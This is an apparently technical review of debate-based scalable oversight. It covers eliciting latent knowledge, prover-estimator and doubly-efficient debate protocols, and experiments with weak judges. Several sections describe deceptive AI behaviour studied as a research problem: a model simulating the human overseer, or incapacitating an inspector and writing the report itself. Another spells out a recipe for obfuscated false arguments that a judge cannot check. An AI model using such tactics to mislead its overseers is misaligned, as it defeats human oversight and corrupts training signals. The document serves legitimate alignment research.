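A self-resolving market could do better, because forecasters who can all read the predictor's information could agree that the diamond is gone without convincing a person. But the payment doesn't depend on which question they are answering. If everyone forecasts whether the camera will show a diamond, each forecaster still does best by estimating the reference, which also describes the camera. Forecasters could easily settle on this because they can all see the footage.

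A real inspection of the vault would reward the direct translator, but in the worst case Christiano and colleagues imagine, the system incapacitates the inspector and writes the report itself. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* suggests making better use of fallible labels by modelling what evaluators believe and interpreting their feedback accordingly. If developers know that evaluators trust the camera, they can take a "present" label to mean only that the footage shows a diamond. The paper also characterises when the feedback remains ambiguous. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses trying to detect a human simulator by its similarity to a model known to predict people. Neither idea depends on debate or a market, so developers could combine them with either method.

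### Truths without an argument the judge can follow

An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is about to get worse but be unable to name the signs. If the nurse had to debate someone who gave tidy reasons for the opposite view, a judge might well side with the opponent. Ngo points out that much human knowledge relies on this kind of intuition and is hard to access even when the person cooperates fully. He thinks expecting debate to extract everything a model knows is unrealistic, and that reliable access to part of it would still be useful. That is a reasonable reply, but developers would need a way to tell which answers they can rely on.

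A model can also learn a pattern from data without having an explanation for it. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* describes a hypothetical world that has machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. A network trained on a few hundred days of observations accurately predicts where the planets will appear many days later. Two debaters with access to the network could tell a judge where Mars will be, but neither could explain why.

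They could, however, point to the network's record. A judge who knows no physics can understand that the network has been right every night for six months. Ngo suggests letting debaters make testable predictions. He says that people argued for thousands of years and learned little outside mathematics, and that the scientific and industrial revolutions followed soon after they began relying on empirical predictions as well. A good record supports further claims of the same kind, but it gives much weaker support to claims that nobody can test, such as claims about what moves the planets or whether anyone has tampered with a camera without leaving a trace.

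*Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* describes a more ambitious response, based on the premise that an overseer must be able to learn or access everything the model knows. Christiano and colleagues explain that a computer searches for the change to a person's understanding of the world that would most improve the person's predictions, with a penalty for changes the person finds improbable. For the planets, the search might find that they move in ellipses around the sun. But the understanding that gives the best predictions might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a thief. Someone who adopted it would predict the footage very well and still not know whether the diamond was in the vault.

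Both methods have a different problem with questions about values. Suppose two thoughtful judges hear every argument about whether a patient should accept severe pain for an extra month of life. One ends with a probability of 0.3 that the patient should, and the other with 0.8. Debate training rewards whichever answer suits the judge it happens to use. A market-making predictor with no information about which of the two will judge does best by forecasting 0.55, which is neither judge's opinion. That forecast may be useful as a description of the judges, but it doesn't answer the moral question.

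Steiner's criticism of debate also covered moral questions, on which people's reactions can conflict with the standards they would endorse on reflection. Searching for answers that people approve of exploits that conflict. Another commenter on Ngo's post proposed training debaters on physics and mathematics, then asking them for a provably safe way to build AI. Steiner replied that deciding what counts as a properly aligned AI is a moral question, and that even with an agreed definition, the result would depend on how well people judge arguments.

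Christiano and colleagues set such questions aside and consider only straightforward ones, like whether the diamond is in the room. They argue that honest answers to these may be enough to use AI safely. Ngo makes the related point that avoiding an existential disaster requires only enough truth to detect one. On this view, disagreement about values matters less, but the undetectable theft is still a problem.

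### Whether one critique is enough

The moderate view is that judges need a good critic more than a debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) propose that one model answer a question, an independent critic assess the answer once, and a judge read both. The critic may agree with the answer, so neither model has to defend a position it judges false. They claim that this provides most of the benefit of debate with less computation, and that further rebuttals add little when judging a finished answer.

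Their two conditions are that the critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and that the judge must check the critic's objections instead of merely noting that the critic disagreed. Developers could test for both before using debate to assign rewards.

Researchers can test the claim about rebuttals by giving the same judge the same answer and critique, with and without the later exchanges. They can also replace the critic with a second adviser who defends an answer too, which shows whether any benefit comes from independent criticism or just from more computation. Comparing debate with cooperation shows whether the rivalry helps. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judge did better with this format than with debate, while the two stronger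 judges did worse. The comparison used only one pair of models, but it suggests that the judges who most need help may find a contest harder to follow.

None of these comparisons shows what happens in training. To find out, researchers would have to train two copies of a model, one on verdicts reached after a single critique and the other on verdicts reached after a full debate, and then check the copies' answers against a hidden key. Elasky and colleagues did not do this, and they say rebuttals might still be useful in training. They also leave open whether their results apply to subjects where no program can check the answer.

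The earlier examples suggest that one critique from Bob should be enough when Alice has written out her entire computation. If she has given only a total of 173 primes, he can't object that she wrongly counted 529, because she hasn't yet said which numbers she counted. The later rounds force her to commit to specifics.

Replies also matter when the critique is misleading. In the Vermeer example, the judge learns about the restorer only if someone is allowed to answer the point about the pigment. A helpful critic might mention the restorer unprompted, but one rewarded for lowering the judge's confidence has a reason to leave it out. Tests of the moderate view should therefore include critics trained to attack correct answers.

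## Can a false answer win through an argument too long to check?

In the prime-counting debate, Bob beats Alice's false total only because he knows at every split which half she has miscounted. The PSPACE theorem assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power, so they always know this. Real debaters have limits, and in 2020 researchers found that people debating physics puzzles could build arguments that exploited those limits.

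### Arguments that nobody could fault

Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that after they changed the rules of their debates to stop evasion and shifting definitions, dishonest debaters turned to long arguments made of plausible steps, at least one of them false. Their opponents knew the conclusion was wrong, often because they had solved the puzzle another way, but could not say which step was false. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could write such an argument for every puzzle they were studying. They saw no easy way to find the flaw short of going through every step.

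Someone can know that an argument is wrong without knowing which step is wrong. For example, an ordinary computer can quickly establish that RSA-2048, a number of more than 600 digits, is not prime, but no known method finds its factors efficiently. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She splits the range where its smallest factor could lie into two parts and claims that the first contains no factor and that the second contains none either. Bob knows that one of these claims is false. If he could always tell which, he could repeat the process on smaller and smaller ranges until he found the factor, which nobody knows how to do efficiently.

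Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool a judge, because Bob can explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than finding its factors. The physics arguments were harder to expose because they looked like honest ones.

They also give a general recipe. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks another claim A that has about an even chance of being true and that neither debater can settle. She asserts "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. She then defends "A" in the same way, using a third uncertain claim B:

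| A | B | "If B, then A" | "If 'if B, then A' holds, then A" | "If A, then F" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Either | True | True | False |
| False | True | False | True | True |
| False | False | True | False | True |

Every row contains one false statement, and nobody can tell which row is the real one. Alice can split "if A, then F" the same way and keep going. After ten rounds she has 1,024 statements. One is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

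When a debate is in ordinary language, the intermediate claims also have to sound like things an honest debater would say. Barnes wrote in 2025 that, under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge fits together, the recipe might not work for arbitrary claims.

### One false step in a thousand

Suppose Alice defends a false answer with a 1,000-step argument that fails if any step is false. One step is false, but neither she nor Bob, her opponent, knows which. Settling a step takes so much work that they can examine only one per debate. If Bob picks a step at random, he finds the false one in an average of 1 debate out of 1,000. Alice wins the rest, so training almost always rewards the false answer.

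Bob can honestly say that one of the 1,000 steps is certainly wrong and that any given step is 99.9% likely to be right. But if Alice's conclusion were true and every step were sound, a dishonest Bob could say the same thing. The judge would see a long argument, an opponent who insists it contains an error, and a step that turns out to be correct.

Checking more steps helps little. Suppose a judge thinks a 1,000-step argument is equally likely to be sound or to have a single hidden flaw, then examines 100 random steps and finds no error. A sound argument would always pass this check, and a flawed one would pass 90% of the time, so the probability that the argument is sound rises from 50% to only 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 53%. After 900 steps with no error, it is still only 91%.

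If the judge rejected every argument too long to check, Alice's false argument would fail, but so would every true conclusion that needs a long argument. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of honest arguments for two of their puzzles, and each had about 30 statements with less than half of the argument expanded. When the debaters' disagreement came down to a single statement, one side might be nearly certain of it and the other 96% sure. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

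Alternatively, the judge could accept any argument that the opponent fails to refute, but under this rule Alice wins 999 debates out of 1,000. Letting Bob win by merely claiming that the argument has an error somewhere doesn't help either, since he can claim this about any argument.

A commenter suggested a second debate about whether Alice's argument is of the suspicious kind. Barnes agreed this was the obvious next step but doubted it would be enough. For example, a physicist who has worked on many similar problems may have good reason to distrust an approach that feels likely to become messy, but find that reason hard to prove to somebody else.

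Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can justify trusting an argument only if a random search would find its flaws. The argument must be either short enough to search with the available computation or robust enough to stay valid unless many of its steps are false. They believed many important decisions have no supporting argument of either kind. Later protocols build on both kinds of argument.

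### Writing out every step

One simple remedy is for the debaters to write out their full arguments before the debate and quote from each other's. Barnes thought people would run debates much like this in practice. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, worked out what such a rule can guarantee.

The protocols are "doubly efficient" because they limit the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater needs only a little more computation than it takes to solve the problem. The judge needs a fixed number of human judgments, however long the argument is. The dishonest debater loses even with unlimited computing power.

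The simplest protocol works like the circuit example. Alice writes down every step, and the judge examines only the one Bob disputes. Stretching a false argument to a thousand steps no longer protects it, because Bob goes through them all before he chooses one. This takes him about as much work as Alice spent writing them. The theorem covers any answer that a person could verify by reading a written argument and checking each step, even if that would take far too long in practice. Two debaters can settle such a question with a few human judgments.

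The proof assumes that the debaters can predict how people would judge any step. During training, they would learn to do this from their general knowledge of people and from earlier verdicts.

People also disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the method to uncertain judgments. Their example is a review of whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice follows a written plan, finds the studies, and decides which to exclude for poor methods. For one study, she predicts that three quarters of human raters would see a clear flaw. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks a group of raters. Alice wins if their answers are close enough to her prediction; otherwise Bob wins.

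Here the number of human ratings needed depends on how quickly small errors add up. If shifting every judgment's probability by one percentage point can shift the final answer's probability by at most *K* points, the number of ratings grows in proportion to *K*². This saves human effort only if *K* is small compared with the square root of the number of steps. For 1,000 steps, the square root is about 32, but *K* could be as large as 1,000 if every step matters. The constants in the proof are also so large that, even with *K* = 1, the protocol as written requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. The theorem describes how the number of ratings grows, and a usable version would need far smaller constants.

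A more basic limit is that somebody has to write the whole argument. This may be feasible for a legal contract, because the text already exists and each passage needs only a justification. But a model that writes software would have to explain every part of the program in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system's own computation can be quite short while the version people could judge is too long for it to produce. The 2023 theorem does not help in that case.

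A more recent proposal removes the opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies protocols in which a single model proves to a verifier that it has done a computation correctly, including the parts that depend on outside judgments. According to Li and colleagues, these protocols work only if the result doesn't change when a small share of the judgments are wrong, or if the judgments have a special algebraic structure. They also require the computation to be spelled out at the start, so the model can't choose how to break a question down as it goes.

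### Estimating where the error might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to debates that examine only a small part of a long argument, but Bob now just has to give reasonable probabilities instead of finding the false step. The original preprint had an error in its main theorem, so this description follows the corrected version of July 2026.

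Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

1. Alice says whether the main claim is true. Bob gives a probability that it is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into subclaims, using a rule that determines the truth of the claim from the truth of its parts.
3. Bob gives probabilities for every combination of true and false subclaims. Together these imply a new probability for the claim.
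4. If the new probability differs from Bob's earlier one in the direction Alice predicted, she earns the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses it.
5. Alice chooses one subclaim, which becomes the current claim. Bob's probability for it carries over, and steps 2 to 5 repeat.
6. At the end, the judge decides whether the last subclaim is true. Alice earns or loses the gap between this verdict and Bob's probability, again depending on whether she predicted its direction.

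Bob's reward is always the negative of Alice's. If Alice's prediction is *a* (1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right"), her expected payment in a round is

*a* × (Bob's new probability − Bob's old probability) / ρ*ᵏ*.

Here *k* counts down from *d*, the number of breakdowns, to 0 at the judge's check, where the verdict replaces the new probability. Each round is therefore worth ρ times as much as the one before. Alice also gets a starting payment equal to the probability Bob gave to her answer, divided by ρ*ᵈ*⁺¹.

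Suppose the main claim is that most of 12 studies soundly show that a drug works. Eight of them do, and Alice truthfully says the claim is true. Let ρ be 4, with one breakdown before the judge's check. If Bob honestly gives the claim a probability of 1, Alice earns a total of 1/16.

Now suppose Bob says 0.2. If he gives honest probabilities for the individual studies, they imply that the claim is certainly true, and Alice earns a quarter of the 0.8 difference. To stay consistent with 0.2, he has to claim that at least two of the eight sound studies are probably bad. His estimates for the eight are then off by at least 0.2 on average, so Alice can choose a study he gave 0.8 or less, which the judge finds sound.

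| Alice's expected reward | Bob is honest throughout | Bob says 0.2, then is honest about the studies | Bob says 0.2, then understates the studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting payment | 0.0625 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| Comparison of Bob's probabilities | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Judge's check | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.0625 | 0.2125 | 0.2125 |

Since Bob loses whatever Alice gains, honesty costs him the least.

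The protocol also handles Alice's false argument with 1,000 steps. Bob says that the conclusion is false and that exactly one step is wrong, but that it is equally likely to be any of them, so he gives each step a 0.999 probability of being correct. If Alice picks a step and predicts that his probability is too low, she gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the remaining case. Her average reward is zero, even though Bob hasn't found the error.

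This works only if Alice doesn't know where the error is either. If she knows and Bob doesn't, she can pick the false step, predict that his 0.999 is too high, and earn 0.999. An honest Alice earns only 0.0625 in the drug example, so she would get a higher reward by giving a false answer and then exposing her own mistake. The theorem rules this out by giving Bob the same abilities as Alice. In a comment under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Irving said that Alice and Bob should be the same model or similar models, and that Bob should be able to see Alice's context or reasoning. If Alice is a much stronger model, he expects the guarantee to fail.

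### Which true arguments survive

The protocol needs Alice's argument to be stable. Suppose she breaks her claim into subclaims, each with a probability of at most ε of being wrong. The breakdown is ρ-stable if the conclusion then has a probability of at most ρε of changing. This must hold for every ε, even if the errors tend to occur together.

The 12 studies meet this condition with ρ = 4. The majority is lost only if at least two of the eight sound studies turn out bad. If each is bad with probability ε, the expected number of bad ones is 8ε, so the chance of two or more is at most 8ε/2 = 4ε.

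The chain of 1,000 necessary steps is far less stable. If exactly one randomly chosen step is wrong, each step has only a 0.001 probability of error, but the conclusion always fails, so ρ has to be 1,000.

That causes trouble when the chain is sound and its conclusion is true. With the payments still set for ρ = 4, a dishonest Bob can again give the conclusion a probability of 0 and each step 0.999. Alice gets no starting payment, Bob's numbers are consistent, and the judge's check earns her 0.001, compared with zero for the false chain. The protocol therefore rewards her barely more for the sound chain than for the false one, although the false one no longer wins.

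| Alice's position | What the theorem guarantees |
|---|---|
| Her answer is true, her breakdowns are stable, and she can answer every subclaim | She can earn at least 1/ρ*ᵈ*⁺¹ on average against any Bob |
| Her answer is false | Some Bob with limited extra computation can keep her average reward close to zero |
| Her answer is true but she has only unstable breakdowns | Nothing, so she may lose |

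In summary, Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that stability is necessary for the protocol to be useful but not for it to be safe. If stable, answerable breakdowns exist for nearly all questions, then Alice answers nearly all of them correctly at equilibrium, where she settles on a strategy and Bob plays the best response to it. The guarantee is an average over questions, so it does not ensure that the truth wins every debate.

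The limit on Bob's computation is also looser than it sounds. The proof builds his strategy by repeatedly correcting it against the true answers, which nobody has during real training. It shows that a good strategy of limited size exists, but not that training will find it. The size limit also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each breakdown. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about 69 billion if each of the 12 studies is a subclaim. In practice, Alice would have to group the studies into smaller sets, which could change how stable her argument is.

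Long debates also make the reward tiny. With ρ = 4 and ten breakdowns, the honest reward is about one part in four million. The protocol still does better than picking subclaims at random. With 12 subclaims per breakdown and five breakdowns, a random search has to cover about 249,000 endpoints, while the protocol needs on the order of 4⁵, or 1,024, debates to produce a useful training signal.

### How common stable arguments are

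The protocol's practical value depends on how many true claims have stable arguments. In her comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the mathematics but said it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The protocol does not solve the examples she originally described. A judge could always avoid being fooled by ignoring every suspicious argument, but her problem was how to recognise the honest ones among them.

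She did see reasons for hope. Obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice. The honest debaters in her experiments may also have used poor tactics, and might have won with several independent lines of evidence instead of one long chain of reasoning. Brown-Cohen and Irving likewise said they had not resolved whether most questions have stable arguments.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest, optimistically, that questions may fall into two groups. Mathematical proofs depend on every step, but a computer can check them if the debaters write them in a formal language such as Lean. Scientific claims rest on fallible human judgment but often have plenty of evidence behind them, so their arguments can be stable. A legal contract doesn't fit well in either group. A misplaced comma can cost millions, as the 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate notes, and no proof checker can decide how a court would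 read the sentence.

Li and colleagues have since shown that different rules can strengthen the guarantee but cannot remove the need for stability. In their protocol, Bob either shows that Alice's breakdown is too fragile or uses its structure to calculate how often to pick each subclaim, without needing to know which subclaims are false. If Alice's answer is wrong, he catches her with probability at least 1/ρ at each level, or 1/ρᵈ over all d levels. This guarantee holds for every question rather than only on average, and each debater's honest strategy works whatever the other does.

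Li and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the number of checks needed by any protocol that can learn about human judgments only by asking for them. The limit counts Bob's questions as well as the judge's. For the chain of 1,000 independent steps, a procedure that is right at least 90% of the time, whether the chain is sound or not, needs at least 800 checks. New debate rules alone cannot get below this number. A better method would have to use something more than the judgments it asks for, such as regularities in how people judge. They leave open whether Bob could exploit the fact that he can solve the same problems as Alice.

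### An attempt to train the protocol

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models with prover-estimator debate. Their main experiment used two copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, one as prover and one as estimator. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension set used in several other debate experiments. Larger AI models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge, with a majority vote over repeated checks.

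Training ran for up to 100 rounds. In each round, the researchers updated the estimator to bring its probabilities closer to the AI judge's labels. They updated the prover only every fifth round, so that the estimator could adapt to it first. This order follows the theory, but it limited the prover to at most 20 updates.

Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its errors varied widely from round to round. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour stayed close to the original model's. Runs with models of 3 and 8 billion parameters did not improve steadily either. The 8-billion-parameter run took four days for 120 rounds.

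A sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run suggests why. The prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level even though it could read the passage, so the judge had nothing useful to check.

Guan and Hou describe this as a collapse into uninformative play and attribute it to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what reinforcement learning can find. The training curves fit a simpler explanation at least as well: the models were too weak to play the game at the start and got too little training to improve. The theorem requires a prover that can answer its own subclaims and an estimator that responds almost optimally, and neither model came close to meeting these requirements. Guan and Hou say the failure is structural and not a matter of scale, but they had no successful run at any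 scale to compare it with. They also say their results do not refute the protocol.

The researchers trained their estimator on the AI judge's labels for subclaims throughout the debate. This made its task easier than in the real protocol, where the judge rules only on the last subclaim. The estimator still failed to learn, so it may be hard to train one that gives good probabilities for loosely worded claims. The experiment provides almost no evidence about obfuscated arguments, because the debates were short and the researchers planted no hidden flaws.

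A stronger test would start with models that can already break questions down sensibly and give calibrated probabilities. Guan and Hou recommend checking the judge's labels first, then training the estimator alone, and only then training both models together on deep arguments with known hidden errors. The test should also include true conclusions whose arguments look equally fragile, because a judge that rejected everything would catch every hidden error.

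Developers can train models on layered criticism at scale. Li and colleagues cite DeepSeekMath-V2, a 2025 system trained by having one model criticise a mathematical proof and another criticise that critique. Its training does not use the prover-estimator rewards, so it cannot show whether they work.

Irving said in 2025 that the experiments since his original proposal had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. He hoped for more debates with people and for datasets designed to expose the problem. Jacob Pfau, who worked with him on debate, suggested debating whether a textbook uses one particular theorem to prove another, with the textbook's proof visible to the debaters but not to the judge. A dishonest debater could then offer a different, valid proof, and the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Barnes wanted well-trained judges who engage deeply with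 each debate, and a demanding standard of success. She would ask whether the judges reach the right answer very reliably, rather than whether they beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

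## Does debate help a judge who lacks skill rather than information?

Most experiments on debate involve no training and only measure how often a weaker judge reaches the right verdict. These tests can show whether the judge's verdicts favour true answers, which is necessary for training on those verdicts to work, but they can't show how that training would change a model.

### Early success with a hidden passage

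The early language experiments used QuALITY's reading questions about long stories. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) summarise them in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Parrish and colleagues (2022) tested one- and two-turn debates between people and found that they did not make judges significantly more accurate. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate helped when skilled people argued but not when GPT-4 replaced them. Khan and colleagues (2024) got good results from debates between language models, with both people and models as judges.

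In the experiments by Michael's and Khan's groups, the judge could see only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. Suppose a question asks why the captain of a spaceship turned back. The honest debater quotes a sentence where an engineer reports a fuel leak. The dishonest debater has no such sentence to quote, and can't invent one if software checks every quotation against the story. The judge reads English well enough to understand the engineer's report and only needed someone to point it out.

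This also explains why debate beat consultancy so clearly in these tests. A consultant arguing for the wrong answer can leave out the fuel leak, and nobody else will mention it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the judges' errors in Michael's human consultancies to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage on QuALITY weakens when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that some of the gain came from finding evidence rather than from better checking.

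A judge who lacks skill already has all the evidence, so pointing it out does little to help. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) repeats Kenton's argument that future systems will probably exceed people in reasoning and creativity as well as knowledge, so hiding a text from the judge reproduces only part of the problem.

### Taking the passage away

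Kenton and colleagues tested both kinds of gap on nine sets of two-choice questions, using 128 questions from each. Three sets came with an article that only the debaters could read. Everyone had the same material for the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science, common misconceptions, general knowledge and questions about images. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and consultants. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models, the weakest with 7 billion parameters.

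Debate beat consultancy on every set when a coin toss decided which side the consultant argued for. Against a judge with no help at all, the results depended on the gap:

| Setting | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
|---|---|
| Article hidden from the judge | Better than a judge without the article, worse than a judge who could read it |
| Same material for everyone, judge somewhat weaker than the debaters | Small advantage or none |

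Khan's group had seen something similar in a few extra tests without hidden text, but there the judge was the same model as the debaters, so it was no less skilled than they were. In the 2024 study, changing the number of turns, giving judges worked examples and letting them reason first also made little difference.

Its most favourable result for debate came when the models chose their own side. When a consultant chose its answer, judges believed it equally often whether it was right or wrong. In debate, where an opponent always argued the other side, judges were slightly less likely to accept a correct choice and much less likely to accept an incorrect one. A developer training on the debate verdicts would therefore reinforce fewer of the model's existing mistakes.

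Kenton and colleagues remained optimistic for two reasons. The theory concerns debaters trained against the judge, and their own debaters had not been. They also suspected that ordinary training teaches models to answer questions but gives them little practice at judging arguments. The small or missing advantage is still not evidence for debate, but experiments that train debaters against the judge, or train the judge to assess arguments, could provide some.

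### How much the debate adds to the judge's own ability

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues got a more favourable result with their benchmark, which measures how much better a model scores when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. They used 100 school mathematics problems, each with a plausible wrong answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The judge was GPT-4o mini, and the debaters were stronger models, some of which had a calculator.

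| What the judge receives | Advantage of arguing for the truth (maximum 2) |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the problem and the two answers | 1.24 |
| One argument for one side | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, with questions from the judge | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |

For a judge working alone, and for a debate in which identical debaters speak at the same time, the squared-error version of the measure equals 4*p* − 2, where *p* is the average probability the judge gives the true answer. The unaided judge's score of 1.24 corresponds to a probability of 0.81, and the best debate score to 0.86. Debate helped by about five percentage points on problems the judge could mostly solve already. Consultancy's low score means that this judge became much easier to mislead once it started asking the consultant questions. Debate scored over one point higher than consultancy, mostly because consultancy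 did so badly.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how the result changes as models improve. They had many models judge one another's debates and gave each model two Elo ratings, the kind used in chess, one as a judge and one as a debater. The chance that the judge picks the right side is

1 / (1 + 10^((*D* − *J*)/400)),

where *J* is the judge's rating and *D* the debaters'. A judge rated 100 points above the debaters should be right 64% of the time. The researchers then compared these ratings with general ability, for which they used the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena.

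On questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but their ratings as debaters stayed flat. A stronger liar also faces a stronger opponent, so the two improvements may cancel out. The same pattern appeared on QuALITY and on a set of logic puzzles, while a fourth set showed little change in either role. Stronger debaters did not fool the judges more often, which is reassuring, but they did not help them more often either. Kenton and colleagues had found that stronger debaters did make judges more accurate, though by less than in Khan's hidden-passage experiments.

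Engels and colleagues also extrapolated from the fitted ratings to a model 400 general Elo points above its overseer, allowing models of intermediate strength to oversee one another in a chain. They estimated that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time, only 1.7 points more often than if the judge tossed a coin. Their estimates for three other oversight games, including finding hidden flaws in code, were 9.4% to 13.5%, but a random player almost never wins those games. Debate's higher success rate is therefore little evidence of which method oversees a stronger model best.

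### One critic and a visible answer

Elasky and colleagues designed their experiment to study the skill gap. A proposer solves a problem, and a critic, which is a copy of the same model, agrees or disagrees with the solution. They then exchange two rounds of speeches. A weaker judge sees the problem, the whole solution and all the speeches, and decides whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defends the same solution without a critic.

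The main experiments used 976 competitive programming problems, where a solution is correct if it passes hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where a model has to infer a rule from coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. The gap between proposer and judge was widest on the puzzles, where the proposer, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5% alone and the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

A judge that approves everything looks accurate whenever the proposer is usually right. The researchers therefore report macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on correct and incorrect solutions and averages the two. The score for each group is

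F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

Suppose 60 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge approves all 100. The judge's accuracy is 60%. Its F1 score is 120/160 = 0.75 for the correct solutions (60 hits, 40 false alarms, no misses) and 0 for the incorrect ones (no hits), so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is only 0.375.

On code and logic, macro-F1 was 14.0 to 15.7 points higher with debate than with consultancy for three of the five pairs of models under the judge's original instructions. One of those gains fell to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the instructions. The other two pairs showed no measurable gain, though the experiment could have missed a gain smaller than about 3 to 5 points.

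*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) added olympiad-style mathematics. This time debate beat consultancy in five of eight cases. The table gives macro-F1 for all eight, with the stronger model listed first and the judge second.

| Task and models | Solution only | Solution and its author's defence (consultancy) | Solution and critic's first statement | Full debate |
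|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic, Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code, Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code, gpt-oss 120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code, Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
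| Mathematics, gpt-oss 120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

The mathematics results favour debate less when the comparison is with showing the judge only the solution. Hearing the author defend a solution (consultancy) made all three judges worse, because they approved more wrong answers. Debate reversed some or all of that decline. For the larger Qwen pair, debate gained 15.5 points over consultancy but only 4.9 over the solution alone. For gpt-oss, the judge did as well with the solution alone as with a full debate, and for the smaller Qwen pair, the judge did better with the solution alone.

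The last two columns show that the rebuttals contributed little. On the three code and logic pairs that benefited, judges gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94% to 99% of cases. This is unsurprising, since the judge sees the full solution from the start.

Extra computation does not explain the gains on code. Replacing the critic with a second consultant that independently solved the problem and defended its solution did not significantly improve the larger Qwen judge and made the smaller one 5.6 points worse.

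### When a critic is useful

Elasky and colleagues compared the pairs that gained with those that didn't. From the difference, they drew their two conditions, that the critic classifies solutions better than the judge and that the judge checks the critic's claims.

Every debater in the code and logic tests was better at checking solutions than at producing them, but two still failed to help the judge. In those two pairs, the judge was already about as good at checking solutions as the critic, so it had nothing to gain from the critic's opinion.

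For the second condition, the researchers read the judges' written explanations and counted how often a judge who reached the right verdict had worked through the solution itself. Judges in the three successful pairs did so in 78–100% of cases, whichever format they saw. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. The smallest Qwen judge's rate fell from 61–67% without a critic to 25–53% with one. With a critic, these two judges mostly summarised who had said what.

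The two conditions held or failed together in all five pairs, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The successful pairs were also the most capable, and two of the three worked on puzzles instead of code. The researchers therefore call their explanation a hypothesis.

Later figures make the second condition less convincing. In the June post, Elasky and colleagues report that, for the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases it labelled correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of the drop arises because questions that defeat a critic are probably harder, but the researchers now suspect that the judges were largely accepting the critic's answers without scrutiny. In the successful code and logic pairs, the judge's macro-F1 was also within 3 points of the critic's, so a developer could have got nearly the same labels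 by asking the critic directly. A judge is valuable only if it can resist a critic that is wrong or dishonest, and these figures provide little evidence that it can.

Where debate helped, it mainly helped judges reject bad solutions. In the three successful pairs, judges approved incorrect solutions 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often than in consultancy, and rejected correct ones about as often. Approving incorrect solutions is the more important error to reduce in training, because it rewards the reasoning that produced them.

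### How the judge's handicap affects the gain

The size of the gain also depended on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the code judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example before deciding, while a simpler prompt left out both instructions. The researchers then tried both prompts again with a stronger judge, the 122-billion-parameter model that was also debating.

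| Judge and prompt | Macro-F1, consultancy | Macro-F1, debate | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
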